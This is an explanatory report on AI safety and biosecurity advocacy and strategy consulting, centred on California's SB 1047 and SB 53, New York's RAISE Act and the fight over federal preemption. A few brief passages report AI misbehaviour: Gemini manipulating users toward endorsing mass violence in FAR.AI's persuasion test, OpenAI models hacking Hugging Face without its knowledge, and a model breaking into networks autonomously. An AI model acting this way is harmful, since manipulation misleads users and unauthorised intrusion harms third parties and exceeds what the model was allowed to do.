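# Policy advocacy and strategy consulting in AI safety and biosecurity: the work, the skills and the effect on governance

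## The organisations between research and government

Policy advocacy is an organised effort to get particular decision makers to take a particular action, through persuasion, coalitions or public pressure. In AI safety and biosecurity, those decision makers are mostly legislators, ministers, regulators and company executives. The action may be a vote for a bill, a change to its wording, or a company's promise to test a product before selling it. Strategy consulting is a much smaller field that has developed alongside advocacy. Its consultants are outside advisers who help organisations choose their goals, targets and methods, and do not usually campaign in their own name.

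Both kinds of work start from the observation that publishing good research does not put it in front of the people who could act on it. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, quotes an unnamed expert: "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." The advice is one-sided, since someone still has to write the research, and the organisations in these fields divide the work accordingly.

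### What the two fields try to prevent

AI safety policy deals with the harm that very capable AI systems could do, either because people misuse them or because their makers fail to control them. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on international AI rules, lists offensive cyber capabilities, large-scale manipulation of human behaviour, loss of human control, autonomous weapons, threats to children, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Some advocates ask governments to make AI developers more open. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report catastrophic incidents. A more demanding request is that models be tested for severe risks before release. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan bill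 in the US Congress, would make this testing compulsory. The Future Society also wants states to agree on "red lines", meaning shared limits on what AI may do, and on a common system for reporting incidents. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that experts disagree about which remedy suits which risk.

Biosecurity policy aims to prevent pandemics, whatever their origin, and to stop anyone from making or using biological weapons. Its advocates ask governments to pay for preparedness, supervise dangerous laboratory work, and require synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check orders and the customers who place them. AI safety and biosecurity increasingly share a problem, because an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), a funder's account of its own grants, cites predictions that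 models able to assist with catastrophic bioweapons will arrive over the next few years. Some organisations already work in both fields. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, with a project to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

### Five kinds of organisation

The names that these organisations give themselves are a poor guide, and it is easier to tell them apart by what they produce.

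Research institutes produce findings. Forethought, in Oxford, published more than 20 papers in its first year, including one on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Other institutes run experiments on AI models. FAR.AI, in California, built a test of whether a model will try to persuade a user of something harmful. According to Founders Pledge, which funds the team, Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence but refused the same request when a user made it directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. A finding can therefore change a company's conduct without a law, though the only account of this case comes from Founders Pledge, which has a reason to present the team's work favourably.

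A think tank researches policy and proposes options, usually without campaigning for a bill. It writes briefings, responds to official consultations, runs workshops and talks with officials. In Brussels, the Centre for Future Generations says its AI programme helps policymakers calibrate how much autonomy AI systems assume, and its biotechnology programme covers biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The centre's *CFG Annual Report 2025* (2026) records a typical year's biological output: a guide to emerging biotechnologies, a workshop on biosecurity and competitiveness, and a submission to the consultation on the European Biotech Act. Its British counterpart, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has worked directly with senior officials on AI and biosecurity for several years.

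The labels fit these organisations loosely. The British centre is now doing what most people would call advocacy, building up polling and a newsroom to defend the UK's AI safety institutions, which Founders Pledge believes have lost some political support under the current government. The Future Society drafts proposals as a think tank would, but it also names "international advocacy" among its methods and helped to organise a Global Call for AI Red Lines that more than 70 organisations signed.

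Advocacy organisations seek commitments from other people, such as a legislator's support, a joint letter, or a few hundred phone calls to a governor. The Future of Life Institute says its mission is to steer transformative technologies "away from extreme, large-scale risks and towards benefiting ...". It works on policy in the US, the EU and the UN, and grades AI companies on their safety practices. Among the purely American groups, 80,000 Hours describes Encode AI as a youth-led organisation that works at federal and state level, and the Secure AI Project as a group that develops and promotes state legislation. Europe has fewer independent groups, and they often act through coalitions. One coalition, the Democratic Tech Alliance, launched at the European Parliament in May 2026. Its members are concerned with technology and democracy in general, so AI safety is only part of what they discuss.

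Advocacy organisations do some lobbying, which is the part of advocacy that the law regulates. It mainly means trying to influence specific legislation or official decisions, though the legal definition varies by country. A public campaign to make people worry about engineered viruses is advocacy, while asking a senator to vote for a particular screening bill is, in most places, also lobbying.

A strategy consultancy gives advice, which can be a plan, a workshop, a critique of someone else's plan or a rehearsal for a television interview. Public evidence about this work in AI safety and biosecurity is largely about one firm, Future Matters, which produced most of that evidence itself.

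Justus Baumann, Vegard Beyer and Rosa Brandt founded Future Matters in Berlin in 2020 to help the climate movement with political strategy. Over the next few years it took on clients in AI safety, biosecurity and effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. It had twelve staff in September 2023 and thirteen in 2025. On Think Tanks' *Future Matters*, a directory entry based partly on information from the organisation, credits it with more than 90 clients. It is a nonprofit funded by clients, individual donors and foundations. In 2023 clients paid for most of its consulting projects. By spring 2025 Future Matters' *Strategic Partnerships Officer in AI Safety*, a job advertisement, described the AI consultations as "primarily pro bono", which suggests that donors now cover more of the cost, although the 2023 statement also covered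 climate work. The organisation calls itself both a think tank and a consultancy. It has also campaigned occasionally, and its list of past projects includes getting German Social Democrat members of parliament to sign an open letter on climate policy. More recently it has turned to bringing other organisations together. Future Matters' *Senior Strategist, AI Governance Field Coordination* (2026), another job advertisement, mentions a standing group of leaders from more than 30 American AI advocacy organisations and a coalition of ten organisations on AI and biosecurity.

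Funders' grants have considerable influence over which of the other organisations exist. Founders Pledge made five grants on frontier AI in the first half of 2026, worth a little over $1 million in total. The recipients included FAR.AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Future Matters. The European AI & Society Fund is the largest dedicated funder of work on technology governance in the EU, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Strength in small numbers*. The AI Safety Fund, which supports research, is a joint venture of philanthropists and leading AI developers, so companies help to pay for the study of risks from their own products.

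### From problem to rule

Textbooks usually divide policymaking into stages in which someone notices a problem, someone drafts options, an authority decides, and officials carry out the decision. Manipulation by chatbots is a convenient example for following these stages.

FAR.AI's test belongs to the beginning, where research institutes do most of their work. It turned a general worry into a result about a particular product. But a result alone seldom makes a public issue. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a review by the Washington think tank Brookings of research on how governments choose what to work on, describes two other ways policymakers come to recognise a problem: public feedback on existing programmes and major events that draw attention. Advocacy organisations try to help policymakers recognise problems by taking findings to journalists and legislators' staff in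 a form that busy people will read.

Think tanks draft many of the policy options, together with lawyers inside advocacy organisations, who write bill text. For example, Founders Pledge reports that Google is the only major developer that tracks persuasion as a formal capability in its published safety framework. To address manipulation, a government could ask the others to do the same. A consultant may then help a client choose among competing proposals. Future Matters says it weighs whether a proposal could pass, whether it suits the client, and how politics is likely to develop.

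Advocates are busiest when a decision is being made. They meet legislators, negotiate over amendments and gather allies, who can be an unlikely mix. According to 80,000 Hours, child safety campaigners, state officials, artists and AI safety groups together defeated a proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025. Industry lobbies too, with far more money. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate by two watchdog groups that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, a figure the groups themselves consider conservative. Defending the status quo is also easier, because opponents may have a dozen chances to kill a bill before it becomes law.

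Officials then have to make the rule work, and researchers become involved again. European law already gives the EU AI Office, which supervises the largest AI models, a mandate over manipulation risks. Its binding enforcement powers over frontier AI were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Founders Pledge judged that the Office lacked the capacity to test for those risks itself, so it paid Apart Research, another research group, to help produce the necessary measurements before the deadline. Founders Pledge argued that a mandate without good tests yields only the appearance of safety. Think tanks also contribute at this stage. For example, the Centre for Future Generations keeps a public tracker of how the EU's existing technology laws are working in practice.

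### The policy window

The stages are useful for sorting out who does what, but they are misleading as a description of how events unfold, because the work often happens in a different order. The public policy scholars Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that policymakers' attention tends to shift suddenly to a new problem before anyone has had time to study options from scratch, so a solution may have to exist before the problem it solves becomes prominent.

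Their explanation follows the American political scientist John Kingdon, who asked how an idea's time comes in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984. Kingdon drew on earlier research for the idea that problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision exist independently of one another and combine unpredictably. He used it to build a model with three "streams". The problem stream is what people currently think government ought to deal with. The policy stream, which Kingdon called the "policy primeval soup", holds the proposals that specialists have worked out. According to Brookings' summary, the proposals with the best prospects are well thought out, technically viable and easy to implement. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

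A policy window is the short period in which the three come together. People pay close attention to a problem, a workable proposal is at hand, and policymakers have both the motive and the opportunity to adopt it. Cairney and Zahariadis note that most windows close before major change happens. Kingdon called the people who make use of the exceptions "policy entrepreneurs". Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes his description of them as people who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". He also compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, which suggests that they need skill but do not create the window themselves.

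DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress that Kingdon's framework is meant for ambiguous situations, in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. AI is such a case, since one legislator may see a child safety issue where another sees a national security issue, and an advocate can approach each of them accordingly. The framework also has implications for funding. An article on evaluating advocacy, excerpted by the campaigners' resource collection Commons Library, concludes that funding research to define a problem is less likely to succeed than funding that research together with advocacy for a proposal that addresses it.

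In the spring of 2026, for example, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos gave governments an urgent problem because it could break into computer networks autonomously. A proposal was ready, because the American and British AI safety institutes already ran voluntary tests of models before release. On June 2 President Trump signed an order directing the government to evaluate frontier models for cyber capabilities before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. Founders Pledge takes this as proof that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond whatever the politics. Kingdon's model supports a narrower reading. The order dealt with cyber capabilities, the danger Mythos had just demonstrated, and a policy window for one proposal does not guarantee another for proposals on bioweapons or manipulation.

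Dozens of AI safety groups separately tracked the release of Mythos, decided whether to engage and wrote responses. Founders Pledge judged that this led to duplicated effort, contradictory messages and missed opportunities. It gave Future Matters $301,600 to run standing groups across roughly 130 organisations, so that the organisations could respond to the next major release together.

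## What advocacy staff do, shown on the AI safety bills of California and New York

California state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote two bills on the safety of the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Wiener, Newsom and many of the same advocates were involved in both, but the second bill required much less and its supporters argued for it differently. The two bills illustrate most of what advocacy staff do and several ways the work goes wrong.

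### Four jobs

80,000 Hours describes four typical jobs in an advocacy organisation. A government affairs lead builds relationships with decision-makers and their staff. In Washington that means congressional offices and agencies, and in the San Francisco Bay Area it can mean senior employees of AI companies. A legal and policy adviser drafts bill text, reviews other people's drafts, and keeps the organisation within the law. A communications adviser turns research and policy positions into material that journalists and legislators can use. An organising director recruits volunteers, builds email lists and local chapters, and runs protests and call-in campaigns.

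Small groups rarely have a separate person for each job. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* lists Nathan Calvin of Encode, the youth-led advocacy group, as both vice president of state affairs and general counsel. This is practical because the same person can negotiate over a bill and judge the legal effect of an amendment.

In Sacramento, outside organisations can also act as a bill's "sponsors", meaning they formally back it and help its author write and pass it. Encode co-sponsored both of Wiener's bills, and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53.

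### Choosing the request and finding who decides

Advocates begin by turning a worry into a request that somebody can grant. One expert told 80,000 Hours that advocates should know "what specific action they want specific people to take", and why those people would find it sensible. The main choice is how much to ask for. A large request does more good if it succeeds and leaves room for concessions, but it gives more people a reason to oppose it.

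SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required the largest developers to test their models for safety before release. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), it would also have required them to accept audits by outside monitors and build a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, and it would have made their legal liability clearer if their technology caused harm.

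Wiener looked for allies both inside and outside the industry. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a press report on the veto, describes how he cultivated researchers who had pioneered the field, worked on amendments with Anthropic, and gained Elon Musk's support. Meta, OpenAI and several wealthy investors fought the bill. In all, 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. When competing firms unite against a proposal, its supporters have either asked for too much or need a plan for withstanding the opposition.

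Advocates also have to decide how to divide their time among the people whose agreement they need. A California bill needs a majority in both houses and then the governor's signature. SB 1047 won both majorities, but Governor Newsom was harder to persuade and vetoed it. His position gave him reasons to hesitate. He pointed out in his veto message that most of the world's leading AI firms are in California (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), so his state had the most to lose if a rule drove them away. Hollywood celebrities had urged him to sign. A campaign can easily mistake such endorsements for progress, and it should worry when its list of supporters grows but the person with the veto still hasn't said what he would accept.

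Newsom agreed that developers needed safety protocols and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he thought SB 1047 might hold back innovation at large companies. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, another press report, summarises his other objection, that the bill applied its standards to large models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. SB 1047 would not have covered a small model that decides who receives medical care, though such a model could also do harm.

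### How the governor's panel changed the ground

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of AI experts and asked it to recommend another approach. In its June 2025 report, the group called for more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers, and third-party assessments of companies' safety practices, an approach it summed up as "trust but verify". Wiener could now present a bill as the advice of the governor's own experts.

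He was ready to do so because he had introduced a placeholder bill in January 2025, about three months after the veto, and filled it in later, rather than waiting for the report to start. Under Kingdon's account of policy windows, this kind of preparation would be advisable, although here the governor had announced in advance that a window might open.

Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, argues that SB 1047 had to fail so that SB 53 could succeed. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Sneha Revanur on how a small team of activists*, she says that the first bill prepared the legislature for the subject, built Encode's working relationship with Wiener's office, and attracted so much attention that Newsom said it "created its own weather system". Encode lost the fight over SB 1047, so this reading suits it, but the sequence of events supports part of her argument. Newsom set up the panel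 in response to SB 1047, and Wiener based SB 53 on the panel's report.

### The brief, the meeting and the follow-up

Before a meeting, advocates prepare a short written brief. The expert who preferred meeting 50 people to writing 50 pages also told 80,000 Hours that advocates should bring a two-page summary, since only the few staff who work on implementation will read the long version. The writer's main choice is what to leave out, but the brief should still tell a legislator's aide what the group wants her to do. Much of the case for SB 53 rested on two points. The governor's experts had recommended disclosure, and the companies had already promised much of it. Wiener's office used the second point in a press release on the California Senate website, which presented the bill as a way to turn the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law and so treat competitors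 equally.

In the meeting, the advocate has to judge when to make the request, when to explain the technology and when just to talk. Legislators' staff have little time, and 80,000 Hours warns that one badly run meeting can cause other groups to lose access too. Even a friendly meeting has probably failed if it ends without a next step, such as an invitation to send draft wording or the name of a colleague to call.

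Advocacy staff also need to meet a bill's opponents. In July 2025, Wiener wrote to several AI companies asking for "feedback and suggestions to improve this bill". *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), a press report on the signing, describes this direct appeal and his work with Newsom's office as a change from the year before. Opponents who are asked for suggestions may ask for provisions that supporters value to be removed, and many of the provisions that Wiener's allies valued were gone two months later.

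Afterwards, staff have to send the promised wording, answer questions and keep asking what has changed. Deciding how often to call takes tact. It is a bad sign when a talkative office goes quiet, especially late in the session, because a bill can change within a day and people who learn of an amendment after the vote can do nothing about it.

### Negotiating the text of SB 53

The July 2025 version of SB 53 was already milder than SB 1047. *SB53 APCP Analysis July 2025* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's privacy committee, notes that developers would have to publish information about their safety practices but would not have to maintain the ability to shut a model down. However, on the panel's advice, the bill would have required yearly outside audits to check that developers were following their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give an auditing industry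 time to grow.

The bill then went to the Assembly's appropriations committee, which considers hundreds of bills in private at the end of the session and decides which may proceed. The committee passed SB 53 on August 29 with an amendment that weakened it. Another round of amendments on September 5 made dozens of additions and deletions. Newsom's office had largely stayed out of the process until August, when it began brokering the final terms.

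That article and *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, both from San Francisco Public Press, trace the changes. The table lists the main changes alongside two duties that had been in SB 1047.

| Subject | Earlier version | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 (July 2025 draft) | None |
| Largest fine for a catastrophic incident | $10 million (original draft) | $1 million |
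| Theft or tampering with a model's weights | Report it if it could create a safety risk (July 2025 draft) | Report it only if it causes injury or death |
| Protected whistleblowers | Any employee, contractor, board member or officer (early drafts) | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Redacted parts of safety plans | Attorney general may read them (SB 1047) | No state power to read them |
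| Ability to shut a model down | Required (SB 1047) | Not required |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told San Francisco Public Press that their theft matters because someone with full control of a model can remove its safeguards through further training.

Wiener also conceded lighter duties for smaller firms. A company that trains a frontier model but has less than $500 million in annual revenue has to disclose only high-level safety details. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the heavier duties apply to five to eight companies. The September amendment made the bill stricter in one respect, lowering the number of casualties that makes an incident catastrophic from 100 to 50.

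Negotiators have to know which provisions they won't give up, even if keeping them means losing the bill. SB 53's sponsors kept published safety plans, reporting of serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and some whistleblower protection. Revanur says Encode also secured coverage of models that companies use internally but don't release. She considers this crucial because the most capable models are no longer public.

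A one-word change to a bill can be a sign that negotiations are going badly. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has helped write California AI bills, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that technology lobbyists ask legislators to replace "shall" with "may", sometimes at the last moment, until the law means nothing. A sponsor should be equally alarmed when a bill's defenders no longer know what it says. In November 2025, a reporter asked Wiener whether SB 53 protected employees who reported a danger before it caused harm. He replied, "I think it would be before or after." According to San Francisco Public Press, the law protects employees who give warning before the harm only if they foresee a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

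The public record shows who took part but not who asked for which amendment. Wiener's office, which wrote the bill and agreed to the concessions, declined to say who had requested them. The Secure AI Project presented much of the technical case for the bill. Encode helped to negotiate and organised support from other groups. Anthropic hired a Sacramento lobbying firm, gave Wiener's office "technical assistance" and endorsed the bill shortly before the final votes. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom in August asking him to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it had signed up to the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, but trade groups that represent some of these companies did, and Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* reports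 that they called for another veto.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on September 12, 2025, and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29.

### Building support

Coalitions are useful because legislators may find parents harder to ignore than an AI safety group. More than 20 technology and youth safety organisations wrote to Newsom in support of SB 53, and KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* names Encode as one of the main organisers. Their letter compared the bill to the rules that social media never had, which people can find persuasive without having a view on whether AI could kill everyone.

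Encode began as a network of student volunteers but found it hard to turn their energy into results, so it switched to uniting groups that already had something at stake. A wide coalition has more influence, but its members agree on less. Revanur says that Encode keeps "very clear internal bright lines" to stop its aims from shrinking to whatever every member can accept.

The late amendments to SB 53 strained this arrangement. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, had supported early drafts but were unhappy with the final whistleblower clause. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, defended the narrower protections, saying that the group wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the companies' fear of losing trade secrets or being "dragged in public" by insiders. When coalition members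 disagree publicly like this over a final text, the group that organised the coalition has probably conceded something without consulting its allies.

### Objections to the bills, and the replies

Opponents most often said that the bills would slow innovation. Assembly member Diane Dixon, a Republican, asked Wiener in a hearing how anyone could be sure that SB 53 would not. He answered that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, the reaction would be much harder on the industry than a "very light touch" bill. Later events partly supported his prediction. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, without its knowledge. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, and California members of Congress responded by demanding much harsher rules. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal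 penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wanted liability or criminal sanctions for companies whose AI breaks the law, and a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. These are only proposals, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected an emergency session with much the same argument as Dixon's.

A more technical complaint was that lawmakers did not know enough to write good rules. Woodside partly agreed, saying, "We don't really know what the harms are going to be." He defended SB 53 as "evidence-generating policy", meaning that companies' disclosures would help legislators decide what to regulate next. This is a good argument for a transparency law, but it makes the loss of some disclosures harder to defend. The final wording does not require a company to report stolen weights until somebody is hurt, and by then the evidence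 is of little use for prevention.

Companies also objected to paperwork and the exposure of trade secrets. Wiener let them redact secrets from their published plans if they gave a reason. Critics replied that a plan is hard to trust if the state cannot read all of it. San Francisco Public Press criticized the fine as trivial for the companies concerned, calculating that $1 million for 50 deaths comes to $20,000 a life. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute argued that a low fine still had value, because companies would have no reason to comply without any financial penalty.

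Even supporters objected that different state laws would produce a confusing patchwork. Anthropic said it would prefer federal rules but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency bills in less than one month*. Wiener thinks it absurd for politicians in Washington to pass nothing themselves while telling the states to do nothing.

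Other critics think SB 53 does too little. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said it would be "nowhere near good enough" if it turned out to be California's only AI safety law. Revanur concedes that many companies were already publishing safety plans. She thinks the law matters because it gives California, a well-resourced state, officials and procedures it could use quickly if Congress does not act.

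### New York's RAISE Act

In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores took a similar bill, the RAISE Act, through the legislature with fewer concessions. The Secure AI Project again played a leading role. The version legislators passed allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences, let state officials inspect most of the redacted parts of safety plans, and required companies to report incidents that showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

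OpenAI and a political committee funded partly by its president then used SB 53 to argue for weakening the New York bill, lobbying Governor Kathy Hochul to bring it into line with California's. Hochul sent the legislature a draft that replaced the whole bill with wording taken almost entirely from SB 53. The sponsors resisted and, in San Francisco Public Press's judgment, kept the stronger provisions on accountability and liability in the act that Hochul signed in December 2025. The $30 million figure comes from the version before those negotiations, so the fines in the final law may differ.

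This case casts some doubt on Revanur's claim that every state law makes the next one easier to strengthen. Illinois supports her claim, because it has passed the third-party audit provision that California dropped. But companies can also defend a weak first law as the standard for other states, and advocates who concede a provision in one state may have to fight for it again in the next.

### The federal moratorium and preemption

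Congress could preempt all of these state laws, meaning it could pass a national law that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

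The coalition against the moratorium was even more unusual than the one behind SB 53. Revanur's list includes conservatives worried about families, mothers who had lost children to addictive AI companions, Nashville singers and Hollywood actors who feared voice cloning, and AI safety researchers. They only had to agree that states should be free to try regulating AI, which is much easier than agreeing on the text of a bill. Revanur adds that the moratorium's supporters never agreed on an alternative, and that industry groups and the White House argued over how much to concede.

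The administration then tried to restrain the states without a statute. An executive order of December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot abolish state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces his objections through the year and shows that pressure can work without a legal victory. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI act with a milder one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the original.

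A Utah bill proposed by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, failed even earlier. It would have required published safety plans and incident reports and protected whistleblowers. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Connecticut's governor, however, signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite the industry's request for a veto.

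In Congress, the main proposal is now the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI.

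Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which changed the bill's prospects. Trahan has since proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. At the beginning of December, nobody had published the new text, and Congress had passed no law preempting state AI safety laws.

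*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate between Fiefia, Butler and Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Schruers said that states might define AI products differently and that smaller businesses would find the differences hardest to afford. His association estimates, based on its own assumptions, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he thinks three years is far too long to freeze state laws on a technology that changes so quickly. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would give companies a common standard without lowering it. Floor preemption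 is closest to Butler's position, but some rules would still differ between states, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as stronger.

### Inside work and public pressure

Advocates disagree about whether to spend their time meeting privately with officials or campaigning in public. Those who prefer working privately see politics as repeated dealings with the same people. A legislator's aide who trusts an advocate will share a draft and explain what the governor might accept, but is unlikely to do either after a hostile press release. These advocates look for solutions that decision makers can adopt under current political conditions, and they accept partial progress.

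Encode followed this reasoning even when it had an excellent opportunity to fight OpenAI. It had filed a court brief against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, and in 2025 OpenAI responded with a subpoena. A sheriff's deputy delivered it to Calvin at home while he was having dinner with his wife. The story brought Encode more attention than it had ever had. Revanur condemned OpenAI's tactics but kept her response measured, because Encode would face the company's lobbyists in every state for years.

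Supporters of public pressure point out that politicians respond to voters, donors and their party as well as to good arguments. They want to change what is politically possible by giving legislators something to lose if they refuse to act. Companies can afford more lobbyists and can always get a meeting, so on this view, advocates who work only through private meetings are competing where their opponents are strongest.

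Wiener's SB 1047 failed after a campaign that involved celebrities and a public fight with the industry, while his SB 53 passed after more private negotiation. The change of tactics may have helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because SB 53 also required much less and had the support of the governor's panel. Private negotiation also had drawbacks. Transformer reported that the companies were making their objections to SB 53 mostly in Wiener's office instead of in newspapers. This made it hard for outside groups to answer an objection or embarrass anyone for making it, and the bill lost its audit requirement within weeks.

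The defeat of the moratorium is better evidence for the effect of public pressure, since the 99 to 1 vote suggests that senators saw no advantage in supporting the moratorium. But the public was asking them to stop something, which is easier for a large group to do than drafting a definition of a reportable incident.

The two approaches came together in California in the autumn of 2026. SB 53 generally requires companies to report only incidents involving death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and advocates complained that this would miss events like the Hugging Face attack. After weeks of public alarm, Newsom ordered state agencies on September 18 to recommend outside evaluators at AI companies, a kill switch, and reporting of a wider range of incidents in which companies lose control of their models. He had vetoed the first two ideas in 2024. His order shows that a proposal can benefit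 from public pressure long after its defeat. It does not prove that organised campaigns can produce such pressure on demand, because the alarm came mainly from the incidents themselves and from an Anthropic researcher's resignation. Wiener told Jefferson Public Radio that he was glad to see his 2024 framework "still being used to guide policy in 2026".

The agencies' recommendations go further than SB 1047 in some respects. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who supports the recommendations, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state would license independent evaluators, could order a company to shut down a dangerous model, and could limit the share of a company's computing power used by AI systems doing AI research. None of this was law when the legislature prepared to return on December 7. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through, but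 when he welcomed the report he did not mention the limit on AI research, which Wiblin would least like to lose.

Advocates will also have to choose between strength and speed. By default, a law that California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both houses, which would make the strongest provisions harder to keep. A bill passed in a special session would need only simple majorities and would take effect about three months after the session ended, but Becerra would first have to agree to call the session.

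## What a strategy consultant does, from first call to final advice

Strategy consultants give outside advice on choices such as whether an advocacy group in Sacramento should pursue a strong bill or one that could pass sooner. A full engagement runs from a first call to a review of how the advice worked out, but many clients want only part of it, such as a critique of a plan they have already written.

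Suppose a California group with five staff hires a strategy consultant because it wants the state to learn within a day whenever an AI developer loses control of a model. The group and its numbers are fictional, but the policies it considers all came up in the debate over SB 53.

### The first call

Future Matters, the Berlin nonprofit, offers a free scoping call, in which consultant and client work out whether the client has a problem that outside advice could solve. Afterwards the consultant should be able to state on one page the question, when the client needs an answer, and what the client will receive. The client has to decide who will take part. If the director of the California group sends a junior colleague to every meeting, she may well reject the final plan for reasons the consultant never heard.

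Clients sometimes bring the wrong question. A group may ask how to get more press coverage before it has decided what it wants readers to do. Consultants can also misjudge what a client needs. Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, writing as a would-be customer in the 2021 post *EA needs consultancies*, warned that even high-quality work can be useless to a client if the consultant overlooks small details.

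Future Matters says it is willing to turn down projects it could not do well, and refers those clients to other advisers. It also accepts only clients who seem "genuinely committed" to reducing catastrophic risks. These rules are sensible because a consultant paid for each project has a reason to accept too many. Free advice creates a different problem, since the client has less reason to refuse help it doesn't need.

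The two sides also agree on a format. Future Matters runs workshops that last from part of a day to several days, and gives advice on call by video or email. A common arrangement is a meeting of one or two hours every week or two, over weeks or months, with the consultants doing research in between. Regular meetings suit a decision that depends on facts nobody has gathered yet. A workshop brings a divided staff into one room, but they can only work with what they already know. Advice on call is most useful to a client that has a plan and runs into something unexpected.

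### Finding the bottleneck

Next, the consultant tries to find out what is holding the client back. They usually read the client's plans, interview its staff and, if possible, talk to somebody the client has failed to persuade. They then write a short diagnosis.

The California group's staff think they need to publish a third report on AI incidents. The consultant speaks to three legislative aides and learns that none of them has read the first two. The group's real problem is that nobody on its staff regularly meets aides. Future Matters has a stated principle for this situation, "Distribution, not product", which means that many good ideas are already detailed enough and somebody needs to take them to the right people. The director now has to accept or reject the diagnosis, which is hard if she founded the group to write reports.

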